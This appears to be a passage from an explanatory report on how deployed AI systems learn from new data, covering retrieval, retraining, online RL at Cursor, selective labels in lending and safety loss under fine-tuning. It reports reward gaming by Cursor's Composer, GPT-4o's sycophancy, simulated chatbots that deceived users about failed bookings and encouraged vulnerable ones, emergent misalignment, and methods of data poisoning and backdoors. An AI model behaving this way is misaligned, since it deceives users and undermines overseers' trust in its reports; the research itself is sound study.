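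Training on the passages alone gave 33.5% correct answers, while adding SEAL's notes gave 47.0%. Notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%. SEAL is slow because each set of notes has to be tested by fine-tuning and evaluating a model, which took 30 to 45 seconds. It also doesn't solve forgetting, as the model got worse at answering questions about earlier passages when the researchers added new ones in sequence.

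### When a long prompt or a database is enough

A developer can often avoid these problems by leaving the weights unchanged and putting new information in the prompt (the context) or in a searchable external memory.

| | Context | External memory | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Limited by the length of the prompt | Practically unlimited | Large, but new and old knowledge can interfere |
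| Undoing a change | Remove the text | Delete the record | Restore a checkpoint or remove an adapter |
| Applying it to new cases | Depends on how well the model uses the examples | Also depends on finding the right records | Can change behaviour without a lookup |

Transformer gives the context limit of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, as about 2 million tokens. If each labelled scam advert takes 200 tokens, the context can hold 10,000 of them, or 20 weeks of labels. Sending them all with each of the million new adverts that arrive every week would require processing up to 2 trillion tokens a week, although storing intermediate results could avoid much of that work. Retrieving the ten most similar labelled adverts from a database would add only 2,000 tokens per new advert.

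Retrieval is a strong alternative to training for supplying facts. In the natural disasters experiment, giving the model the right article produced slightly better answers than the best training method. But a real search system would sometimes fetch the wrong article, so the 91% score with retrieval is closer to an upper limit than to what a company should expect.

Retrieval also makes mistakes easier to correct. If the company finds that a specialist mislabelled an advert, it can delete that record. But if it has already trained the filter on the advert, restoring an earlier checkpoint would also undo everything else the filter has learned since.

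Training is more useful when the filter needs a skill that a few retrieved examples can't convey. On the tool-use task, where examples in the prompt raised the score from 42% to 100%, each example was an expert's answer to the exact question the model faced. No such answer exists for a new kind of scam, so that result may not carry over to the filter. It probably makes sense to store this week's examples in a database and train the filter on them later, once the specialists have checked them.

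### The dispute over how hard the problem is

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and predicted that researchers would not solve it in the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed on Patel's podcast that it was a major gap. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August that there was some evidence the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

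Transformer, which reports these views, also quotes people who think the question matters less than it seems. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects that larger systems will need no special method to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that AI could transform the world even if models never learned continually.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a solution. If a solution means adding new knowledge to a model without retraining it from scratch, the evidence supports Amodei. Developers were doing this at a large scale by 2024. Ibrahim and colleagues describe how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, continued training its DeepSeek-V2 model on 6 trillion tokens, 30% of them old data. The model became much better at programming and kept most of its ability with ordinary language. In October 2026, *SFT-as-Context Mitigates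 Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* found that further reinforcement learning caused almost no loss in several models' ability to follow instructions.

As of December 2026, the published experiments still fall well short of a solution, if that means learning on the job as a human employee does. Researchers chose the data, the tasks and the rewards, and decided when to stop training. The tests of new skills covered only three to five tasks in a row, and the 114-month sequence tested how well small models predicted text, not whether they became better at a job. Leading laboratories may have better methods that they haven't published, but on the public evidence Douglas's prediction has not come true.

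## How do deployed systems take in new data today?

Companies already update their models without a general solution to continual learning. They retrain on a schedule, train continuously on incoming data, adjust the weights according to users' reactions, or add examples to a database that the model retrieves from. The choice depends mainly on how quickly labels arrive and whether the company can keep its old data.

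### Nightly retraining at Meta

Meta trains its AI models on more than 20 types of hardware, and the same job can run much faster on one type than on another. *Look Before You Launch* (Askari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes LEAP, a Meta system that predicts how fast each job will run on every suitable type. LEAP ranks the types by speed per unit of cost and passes the ranking to the program that assigns jobs to machines.

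Labels are almost free here, because Meta measures the actual speed of every job it runs. Each night, an automatic process does the following:

1. It trains new models on the last 30 days of data, about 750,000 job attempts.
2. It tests them on the most recent day, which it held back from training.
3. It saves them as a new version that nobody can alter.
4. It changes a pointer, the stored reference that tells the live system which version to load.

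Test runs never change the pointer. Engineers can also switch LEAP on or off for one type of job at a time, which limits the damage from a bad update. If LEAP fails, it returns an empty ranking, and Meta assigns the job as it would without LEAP.

Over 30 nightly retrains, 77% of LEAP's predictions were within 20% of the measured speed. Accuracy varies by a point or two from night to night, so a small dip after one retrain is weak evidence of a fault. On the jobs covered by the lookup table that LEAP replaced, 85% of LEAP's predictions were within 20%, compared with 53% of the table's. Askari and colleagues estimate that LEAP saves about 3% of the computing cost of training.

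LEAP rebuilds its models from stored data, so it needs no special protection against forgetting. But it has a milder version of the selection problem in active learning. Meta gets a label only for the hardware a job used, and LEAP's rankings influence which hardware that is, so LEAP may get few labels for hardware it wrongly ranks low.

How often to retrain depends on the product. In *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026), retraining after every five batches of material cut out-of-range predictions by about 80%. It worked both after a sudden process change and during gradual drift. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) notes that most methods still retrain on a fixed schedule or when a simple threshold is crossed, without weighing the benefit of an update against its cost or allowing for labels that arrive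 late.

### Continuous training on advert clicks

Online advertising supplies labels even faster, since a user either clicks an advert or doesn't. *Data Efficiency for Large Recommendation Models* (Jain, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google trains the models that predict these clicks. A new model first trains once on each of hundreds of billions of past examples, in chronological order. It then trains on billions of new examples a day to keep up with users' behaviour.

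Google gets the labels automatically, but training on them takes computation, so it leaves out many of the adverts that nobody clicked. Suppose there are 250 non-clicks for every click, and training keeps one in ten of them. The model would then see 25 non-clicks for every click and put the chance of a click at 3.8% instead of 0.4%. Google prevents this with importance weighting, which in this example would count each retained non-click ten times. Jain and colleagues also describe sampling rules that favour examples the model is less sure about. These rules resemble uncertainty sampling, but they are used to save computation rather than labelling.

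Before launching an improved model, Google runs an A/B test, a live comparison in which different groups of users get different versions. The new model's accuracy has to be steady by then, or the result would depend on when the test took place. Some models kept improving for a long time after Google stopped leaving out examples. Jain and colleagues therefore recommend leaving out some examples throughout online training as well, which lowers accuracy by a small, constant amount but lets the model settle sooner.

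A click model mainly has to predict tomorrow's clicks, so forgetting users' habits from last year may do little harm. A scam filter still needs to catch old scams, because scammers can bring one back once the filter stops catching it.

### Cursor's updates from users' reactions

The American company Anysphere makes Cursor, a code editor with its own language models. One of them, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the training with a simplified reward. Tab gets 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

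0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so Tab learns to show nothing when p is lower. The real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of making further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Cursor uses a policy gradient method, a form of on-policy reinforcement learning, so each update makes the existing data out of date. Cursor therefore releases each new checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and collects users' reactions to it before the next update. This cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025.

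The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before. Nearly all of the improvement came from removing suggestions users didn't want.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar process for Composer, Cursor's agent model, which edits code and runs commands at a user's request. Each cycle turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards and updates all the weights. Cursor then runs regression tests to check whether the new version is worse at anything the old one could do, and releases it if it passes. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

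In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

Composer also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

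In a less obvious exploit, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it got no penalty for code it didn't write. The share of replies with edits began to fall sharply, and Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing. That is intentional, because an unwanted suggestion distracts the programmer, but an agent that keeps asking questions isn't doing the work its user requested.

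Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to get away with, because real users notice when their work isn't done, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. Cursor did find new reward exploits when it trained a later model, Composer 2.5, on 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2. But users' reactions reveal a problem only if the company measures them the right way. Cursor could see the excess questions because it tracked how often Composer edited code. A company that tracked only the reward might have mistaken the change for progress.

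### New examples without new weights

Google can start enforcing its policy against some new kinds of forbidden advert within days, without retraining a model. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which adds stored examples and reasoning to a language model's prompt to help it classify a new advert.

The scam filter could use this to respond quickly to rental scams. A specialist who finds a scam advert on Monday could store it with a note that the advertiser demands a deposit before any viewing. When a similar advert arrives on Tuesday, the system would retrieve that example. It would also retrieve the example for honest rental adverts, so the company should store some honest ones too, or false alarms may rise.

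*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, calls for version control and regression tests whenever learning changes a model's weights. The same precautions make sense for a retrieval store, since one new entry can change the verdicts on thousands of adverts. The survey also suggests using active sampling to separate problems that new context can solve from those that need retraining.

### When a factory can't keep its old data

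Retraining from scratch requires old data, and factory machines can produce too much data to store. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) examines this problem at Bosch, the German engineering company, across 25 product configurations introduced over five years. A model that predicts when machines need maintenance has to learn each new configuration while still working on the older ones, which remain in production. Like the scam filter, this is an example of domain-incremental learning.

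The study combined continual learning with robust optimisation, which looks for decisions that still work well when predictions are somewhat wrong. It compared continual learning with several alternatives:

- ordinary fine-tuning on each new configuration
- domain adaptation, which adjusts a model to a new kind of input
- online learning
- a separate model for each configuration

Compared with these baselines, continual learning made better predictions and reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40%. This is some of the best evidence that continual learning is useful in industry, because the data come from real machines and the old tasks still matter. But the result applies to factories that can't keep all their sensor data. It doesn't show that continual learning beats retraining on a complete archive, which is often possible when the examples are as small as adverts.

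Smaller projects support the same conclusion. HKHLR, a supercomputing network in the German state of Hesse, describes 260 experiments on forecasting industrial electricity demand. Continual learning did better than both a fixed model and one retrained only on new data.

*Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use replay without storing old data. Training tends to place the boundary between classes as far as possible from the nearest examples, so the final weights contain information about those examples. The method, ReCL, reconstructs approximate old data from the weights and mixes it with the new data. ReCL reduced forgetting on public data sets and on data from a Bosch machining process. The reconstruction also suggests that deleting old records may not remove their contents from a model.

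### A week of the scam filter

Active and continual learning can be combined in one loop: logging data, selecting examples, labeling them, updating the model with replay, testing it, releasing it in stages, and rolling it back if necessary. *A continual active learning approach to adapt neural networks to distribution shifts* (Bauer, Trattnig and colleagues, 2025) combines the two for quality monitoring in factories, where products and defects change.

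The Google filter described in *Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) is a closer model for the scam filter. Google's filter is designed to catch adverts that are offensive only beside a particular search, such as a "night out" dress shown to someone looking for a child's graduation dress. It handles about 100 billion search-advert pairs a day. In a live A/B test, it cut offensive pairs by more than 80% without raising the rate of false alarms.

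Suppose the scam filter blocks 9,000 of this week's million adverts and passes the other 991,000. The company logs every advert with its score, the verdict and the version of the filter. It needs to sample from both groups, because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, adverts that reached users don't include the violations that existing filters already catch. It could divide its 500 labels like this:

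| Labels | How the company picks the adverts | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | The filter is unsure about them, and they come from different clusters | Training, then the replay buffer |
| 100 | At random from all traffic | Training, then the replay buffer |
| 100 | At random, 50 from blocked adverts and 50 from passed ones | Testing only |
| 50 | The old and new filters disagree about them | Deciding whether to release |

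The specialists label the first 450 by Thursday. If 2,000 rental scams are getting through, the random picks have about a 26% chance of including at least one. Finding one could lead the company to many more if it searched as Google's system does, by linking adverts with similar images or web pages and using known violations to find other likely ones.

On Thursday night, the company trains a copy of the filter on the 350 new training examples and 350 old ones from the buffer. An update of this size can help. In *G-CAST* (2026), fine-tuning an online shopping agent on 94 examples and training it with reinforcement learning on 500 raised its cumulative reward from 0.907 to 0.924.

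On Friday, the new filter has to pass a regression test on known scams of every type, so that a gain on investment scams can't hide a loss on lottery scams. The company then runs it on the week's million adverts and compares its verdicts with the old filter's. Only the disagreements affect which filter is more accurate, so the last 50 labels go there:

- The new filter blocks 2,000 adverts that the old one passed. Of 40 that the specialists check, 34 are scams, which suggests about 1,700 extra scams caught and 300 extra false alarms.
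- It passes 400 adverts that the old one blocked. Of 10 that they check, 5 are scams, which suggests about 200 extra scams missed and 200 fewer false alarms.

Overall, the new filter catches about 1,500 more scams a week and blocks about 100 more honest adverts. The estimate from 10 labels is rough, but even if all 400 adverts in that group were scams, the new filter would probably still catch over 1,000 more.

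The company then sends 5% of one day's live adverts, about 7,100, through the new filter. The old filter would block about 64 of these, and the new one should block about 76. If it blocks 200, the engineers stop the release. A test this small can reveal a serious fault but not a subtle one, so the company increases the share gradually and keeps checking.

To roll back, the engineers point the live system to the previous version, so they need to have kept a copy. They must also restore the old replay buffer or remove the faulty examples. Otherwise, if a batch of wrong labels caused the problem, next week's training would bring it back.

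Kumar and colleagues also monitor their model's average score and raise an alert when it changes significantly. This could reveal a sudden flood of unfamiliar adverts, but the scam filter scores each rental scam at only 0.01, so these scams would barely affect the average. Google's larger model also periodically checks samples of live traffic, which might catch some of the smaller model's confident mistakes.

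### Why the buffer and the test set need random examples

The query strategy picks the 250 adverts that are hardest for the filter to classify. If their scores are near 0.5 and the filter is well calibrated, it will be wrong about roughly half of them. Suppose it blocks 1,800 honest adverts and misses 2,800 scams over the week. Its true error rate is then 0.46%, and testing it on only the selected adverts would give a rate about a hundred times higher.

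The company can make a fair estimate from the random test adverts if it weights them correctly. Each of the 50 blocked adverts represents 180, so if the specialists find 10 honest ones, the company can estimate 1,800 false alarms. Estimating missed scams would still take many weeks of results, because each of the 50 passed adverts represents 19,820.

After a year, a replay buffer with only selected adverts would contain 13,000 borderline cases, about half of them scams. Replaying them would help preserve the filter's verdicts on difficult adverts, but would do less to preserve those on ordinary honest adverts, which make up most of the traffic. If the false alarm rate on honest adverts rose by half a percentage point, the filter would block almost 5,000 more of them each week.

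Importance weighting can't fully correct this if the query strategy always takes the 250 highest-ranked adverts, because the others can never be selected. The 100 random training adverts give every advert some chance of entering the buffer. But the company has to keep the test adverts out of the buffer, because a filter trained on them would appear more accurate than it is.

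## What goes wrong when a system learns from its own users?

The scam filter's specialists can label an advert whether or not the filter blocked it. Many systems lack that check because they learn only from the results of their own decisions. An early mistake can then prevent the system from collecting the data that would correct it. Users may also reward answers that are bad for them, and outsiders can plant bad examples.

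### A lender that never sees its mistakes

A lender must grant a loan to find out whether the applicant will repay it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) describes the same problem in recruitment, where a firm learns how good a candidate is only if it interviews them.

Suppose a lender earns $100 on every $1,000 loan that the borrower repays and loses $900 on every default. It breaks even when 10% of borrowers default, so it refuses anyone whose predicted risk is higher. It gets 1,000 applications a month from freelancers, 5% of whom would default. But 3 of the first 20 freelancers to get loans defaulted. Three or more defaults in 20 loans would happen by chance about 8% of the time. The model learns a 15% default rate for freelancers, so the lender stops lending to them.

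From then on, every retraining uses the same 20 freelancers and produces the same 15%. The lender gives up an expected profit of $50 per loan, or $50,000 a month, and its records don't show the loss.

The opposite mistake would correct itself. If the model had underestimated a risky group's default rate, the lender would have granted the loans, seen the defaults and raised its estimate. Most of the errors that last are therefore wrongful refusals.

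Now suppose the lender approves a random 2% of the freelancers it would otherwise refuse, or 20 a month. Once it knows the outcomes of six months of these loans, there is a 96% chance that its estimate of their default rate has fallen below 10% and it starts lending to freelancers again. If freelancers actually defaulted at a rate of 15%, the 120 random loans would have cost about $6,000. That is much less than the $50,000 a month the lender could lose by wrongly refusing freelancers, though it has to wait for borrowers to repay or default.

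Retraining can even make the model more confident in its mistake. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which every loan applicant would repay, but the starting model favours a group that makes up only 10% of them. The lender accepts only that group, and everyone in it repays. Retraining then puts as much weight as possible on the feature that distinguishes the group, so the model gives the other 90% the lowest predicted chance of repayment it can. A model trained on all the applicants would have treated both groups alike.

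### What random loans revealed

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) measures the problem using rare data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 39% of the borrowers Monedo had accepted in the usual way.

A lender that tests its model only on accepted borrowers will overestimate how well the model works. In a simulation with 500 rounds of lending and retraining, such a test predicted a default rate of 1.4% among the applicants the model would accept, but the true rate was 21%.

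The study by Kozodoi and colleagues is good evidence for using random decisions to measure a model. They didn't retrain on the random loans, so the study doesn't show how much retraining would have improved Monedo's decisions.

The study also tested ways to guess the missing outcomes, the crudest of which assumes that everyone the lender refused would have defaulted. On Monedo's data, this raised the default rate among accepted applicants from 23.9% to 31.4%. The study's own method labels only the refused applicants whose outcomes a simple model predicts most confidently, and it lowered the rate from 23.9% to 22.1%. In the simulation, it recovered about a quarter of the performance lost to missing outcomes.

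Correcting the test helped more than correcting the training data. To correct the test, Kozodoi and colleagues repeatedly assigned random outcomes to the refused loan applicants, with probabilities based on their risk scores, and averaged the results. This reduced the typical error in the predicted default rate from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3.

Valdrighi and colleagues suggest a more cautious form of retraining. For each refused applicant, the lender sets a range for the chance of repayment and trains the model against roughly the worst case within it. They prove that each update stays within a limited distance of the one the lender would have made with every outcome known. The limit is proportional to the share of applicants refused times the average width of the range. If the lender refuses 60% of applicants and its ranges are 20 points wide, that product is 0.12. If the lender knows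 nothing about the refused applicants, the ranges are 100 points wide and the product is 0.6. The method came close to training on complete data in a lending simulation, but the method depends on the lender's ranges being right.

### The GPT-4o update

Users usually react in some way to whatever a chatbot answers, but a thumbs-up shows only that the user liked the reply. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a model became more sycophantic after the company gave such reactions more influence. A sycophantic model flatters users or agrees with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

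On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

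The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* cites a CNN example in which a user said they had stopped taking their medication and ChatGPT replied, "I am so proud of you."

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automatic tests of the model's behaviour, which generally looked good, and an A/B test with a small group of users, who liked the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose to trust the users' reactions. None of the tests used to decide on the release tracked sycophancy. The A/B test used thumbs ratings as one of its measures, so a model that had learned to win approval would tend to do well on it.

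By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. Its account, written days later, has no results for these changes. It does show the value of keeping an old version ready to restore, though that helps only after someone has noticed the problem.

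### Why approval is a poor measure

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of an AI assistant. In a benchmark test where a user pressured the assistant, a version instructed to put accuracy first answered correctly 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for a strongly sycophantic one. But people who used the assistants for everyday tasks rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They did not rate the ordinary version significantly differently from the sycophantic ones.

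*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined ratings from real users. Conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, value judgements or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when a conversation had actually distorted the user's value judgements or actions, but it stayed high when the conversation had distorted their view of reality, perhaps because people who believe something false don't know that they should complain.

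### Models that singled out susceptible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when developers train a chatbot on user approval for several rounds. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then collected new ones.

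In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use. Most of them rewarded sound advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement to give in. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving the others sound advice. Even if it had encouraged every user in the 2%, 98% of its conversations would have looked normal. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

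In another setting, the chatbot's booking tool failed, and users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

The researchers tried two countermeasures:

- **Adding safety data.** Even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They did improve the model's scores on standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence.
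- **Filtering the conversations.** A separate model removed harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

All the users in the experiment were simulated, so it can't show how many real people would reward harmful advice. It does show that a very small share may be enough for a model to learn to give it. The experiment also suggests that developers should check what a model does as well as how users rate it, as Cursor did when its coding agent began avoiding risky edits.

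### How a rewarded style spread

A reward can also change behaviour in places where the developer never applied it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of using the word "goblin". The habit first became clear in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, when use of the word in ChatGPT's replies had risen by 175%.

OpenAI later found that the habit was concentrated in "Nerdy", a personality users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so on average a Nerdy reply contained about 78 times as many as other replies. The cause was a reward meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style. In 76.2% of the data sets OpenAI checked, the reward gave higher scores to replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to replies to the same tasks that didn't.

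OpenAI applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without that personality as with it. Developers often reuse a model's replies as examples for later fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. As with the lender, the system's earlier behaviour had shaped the data it learned from.

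In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. Retiring Nerdy removed the replies that mentioned goblins most, so the drop doesn't show that the model's other replies mentioned them less. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction against them to its coding tool, Codex.

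Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to count, but the same process could presumably spread a habit such as overconfidence, which can't be found by searching for a single word.

### Bad data from outsiders

The goblins were an accident, but Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that an attacker could also deliberately steer a system that keeps learning. The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft designed to learn from its conversations and released on Twitter in March 2016. Users got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day, blaming a coordinated attack. Some of the worst posts merely repeated users' words on request, so it's unclear how much Tay had learned.

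Planting harmful examples in training data is called data poisoning. It can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Developers once had some reason to think larger models were safer, because they train on more text, and an attacker who had to poison a fixed share of it would need to plant more examples.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were not. If success depended on the share, the largest models would have needed over 5,000. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of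 those models' training text.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But they tested only simple behaviours and didn't check whether the backdoors would survive the safety training developers normally do before release.

Continued training on clean data alone has some support as a defence. When Souly and colleagues tried it, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They recommend research on filtering data and detecting backdoors but didn't test either.

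### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean data can also strengthen the effect of poisoned data when a model trains on both together. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) had a language model generate 5,000 lists of numbers under an instruction to answer only in German. All the requests for these lists came from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the model trained on them alone never answered in German. A copy trained on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary lists requested by other users answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

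Extra training didn't explain this, because training on the poisoned lists alone for just as long had no effect. Their explanation is that the name and the number task always appear together in the poisoned data, so the model tends to link German to the task. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the better clue. They express this in a simple formula for the share of the behaviour that the model picks up:

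L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the name, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean lists raises this to 76%.

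The effect can also undermine a safety measure. Developers sometimes pair training examples of cheating with an instruction that explicitly asks for it, so that the model won't cheat without the instruction. When Clarke and colleagues trained a model only on such examples, 6.7% of its replies under the instruction were harmful or otherwise misaligned. When they made 80% of the examples clean, the rate under the instruction rose to 15.7%, while the rate under an ordinary prompt stayed near 4%.

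These results are compatible with the finding that later clean training weakens a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data, and most of their poisoned sets had little effect alone. Their language models were also small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

A developer who tests each batch of data separately can therefore miss a backdoor that appears only when the batches are combined. Checking the content may not help either, since the number lists contained nothing suspicious. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that reveal where each batch came from, such as distinctive templates, before combining the batches, but they haven't tested whether this works.

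## Does further training weaken a model's safety training?

Further training often weakens a model's safety training, even when the new data are harmless. Safety training adjusts the same weights that hold a chatbot's other abilities, so a later update can erase its habits of refusing dangerous requests and answering honestly, as it can any other skill. Mixing safety examples into each update prevents most of the loss of refusals, but it may also make the model refuse harmless requests more often. It's much less clear whether a long series of updates could also change an agent's goals.

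Refusals may be especially easy to lose because they depend so much on how a reply begins. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites earlier findings that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, so that it opens with a phrase such as "I can't help with that". Fine-tuning data usually consist of requests followed directly by answers. Training on thousands of these presumably makes the model less likely to open with a refusal, and once a reply has started as an answer, little stops it from continuing as one.

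### One round of harmless training

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that fine-tuning on common, harmless data sets weakened models' safety training, though less than harmful data did. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) calls this weakening a structural property of fine-tuning itself.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treated the weakening of safety training as catastrophic forgetting. They first trained models to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned them on a customer's data for maths, coding or judging the sentiment of a text. The models complied with harmful requests more often afterwards, and more often still if the customer's data included harmful examples. Methods designed for continual learning consistently reduced this effect. The most effective method stored harmful requests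 with the safe model's outputs and trained the updated model to match them.

These experiments cover only a single round of fine-tuning. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue, partly by analogy with such training, that systems that keep learning could lose their safeguards. Experiments with several rounds of training more closely resemble continual learning.

### Several rounds in a row

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two models on three harmless tasks in a row: completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, and they tried all six orders. After each task, they gave the model 240 harmful requests and had another model judge the replies. The table shows the share of requests that the models complied with, averaged over the six orders.

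| Model | Before | After one task | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.1% | 64.3% | 70.8% | 68.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.8% | 23.2% | 29.7% | 33.5% |

The losses accumulated, but most came from the first task, and Mistral's average improved slightly after the third. Three updates are too few to show whether the rate would level off or keep rising over hundreds.

The order of the tasks also mattered. Llama's rate of harmful compliance rose to only 10.4% when it learned the science questions first, but the final rate averaged 47.7% when it learned them last. A developer therefore can't assume that a data set once approved as safe will have the same effect on a model that has since learned something else.

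Part of this change is a general loss of caution. Llama originally refused 72.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, but only 12.3% after the three tasks. Many users would consider this drop an improvement.

Guo and colleagues measured safety more broadly, averaging scores for refusing harmful requests, being truthful and avoiding social bias. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama chatbot on medicine, then law, then programming. Its safety score fell from 91.4 to 43.6, so the damage probably wasn't limited to refusals.

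### When narrow training has broad effects

A model can keep refusing harmful requests and still become dangerous in other ways. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. Some of these answers praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

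In Betley and colleagues' control experiments, training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, such as for a security lesson. They therefore suspect that the model learns from the intention the answers seem to express, not just from their content. Models trained to comply with harmful requests didn't become broadly misaligned either, which suggests that emergent misalignment is different from losing refusals.

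Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but in only five of the 12 open models they trained on insecure code. Three of the five became misaligned in one of their two training runs, and two did in both. Those two, the chat versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, each have more than 200 billion parameters. But Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, produced emergent misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by training it on bad financial advice, so the size at which it appears probably depends on the training data.

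The two groups also disagree about whether stopping the training early is a solution. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure coding task before their answers became measurably more misaligned than those of models trained on secure code. Betley and colleagues concluded from a 32-billion-parameter model that learning the task and becoming misaligned weren't separate enough for early stopping to work. Even if early stopping works for one training run, it may not work for a system that learns continually. Each update starts where the last one ended, so several updates that are each short enough to be safe could together make the model misaligned.

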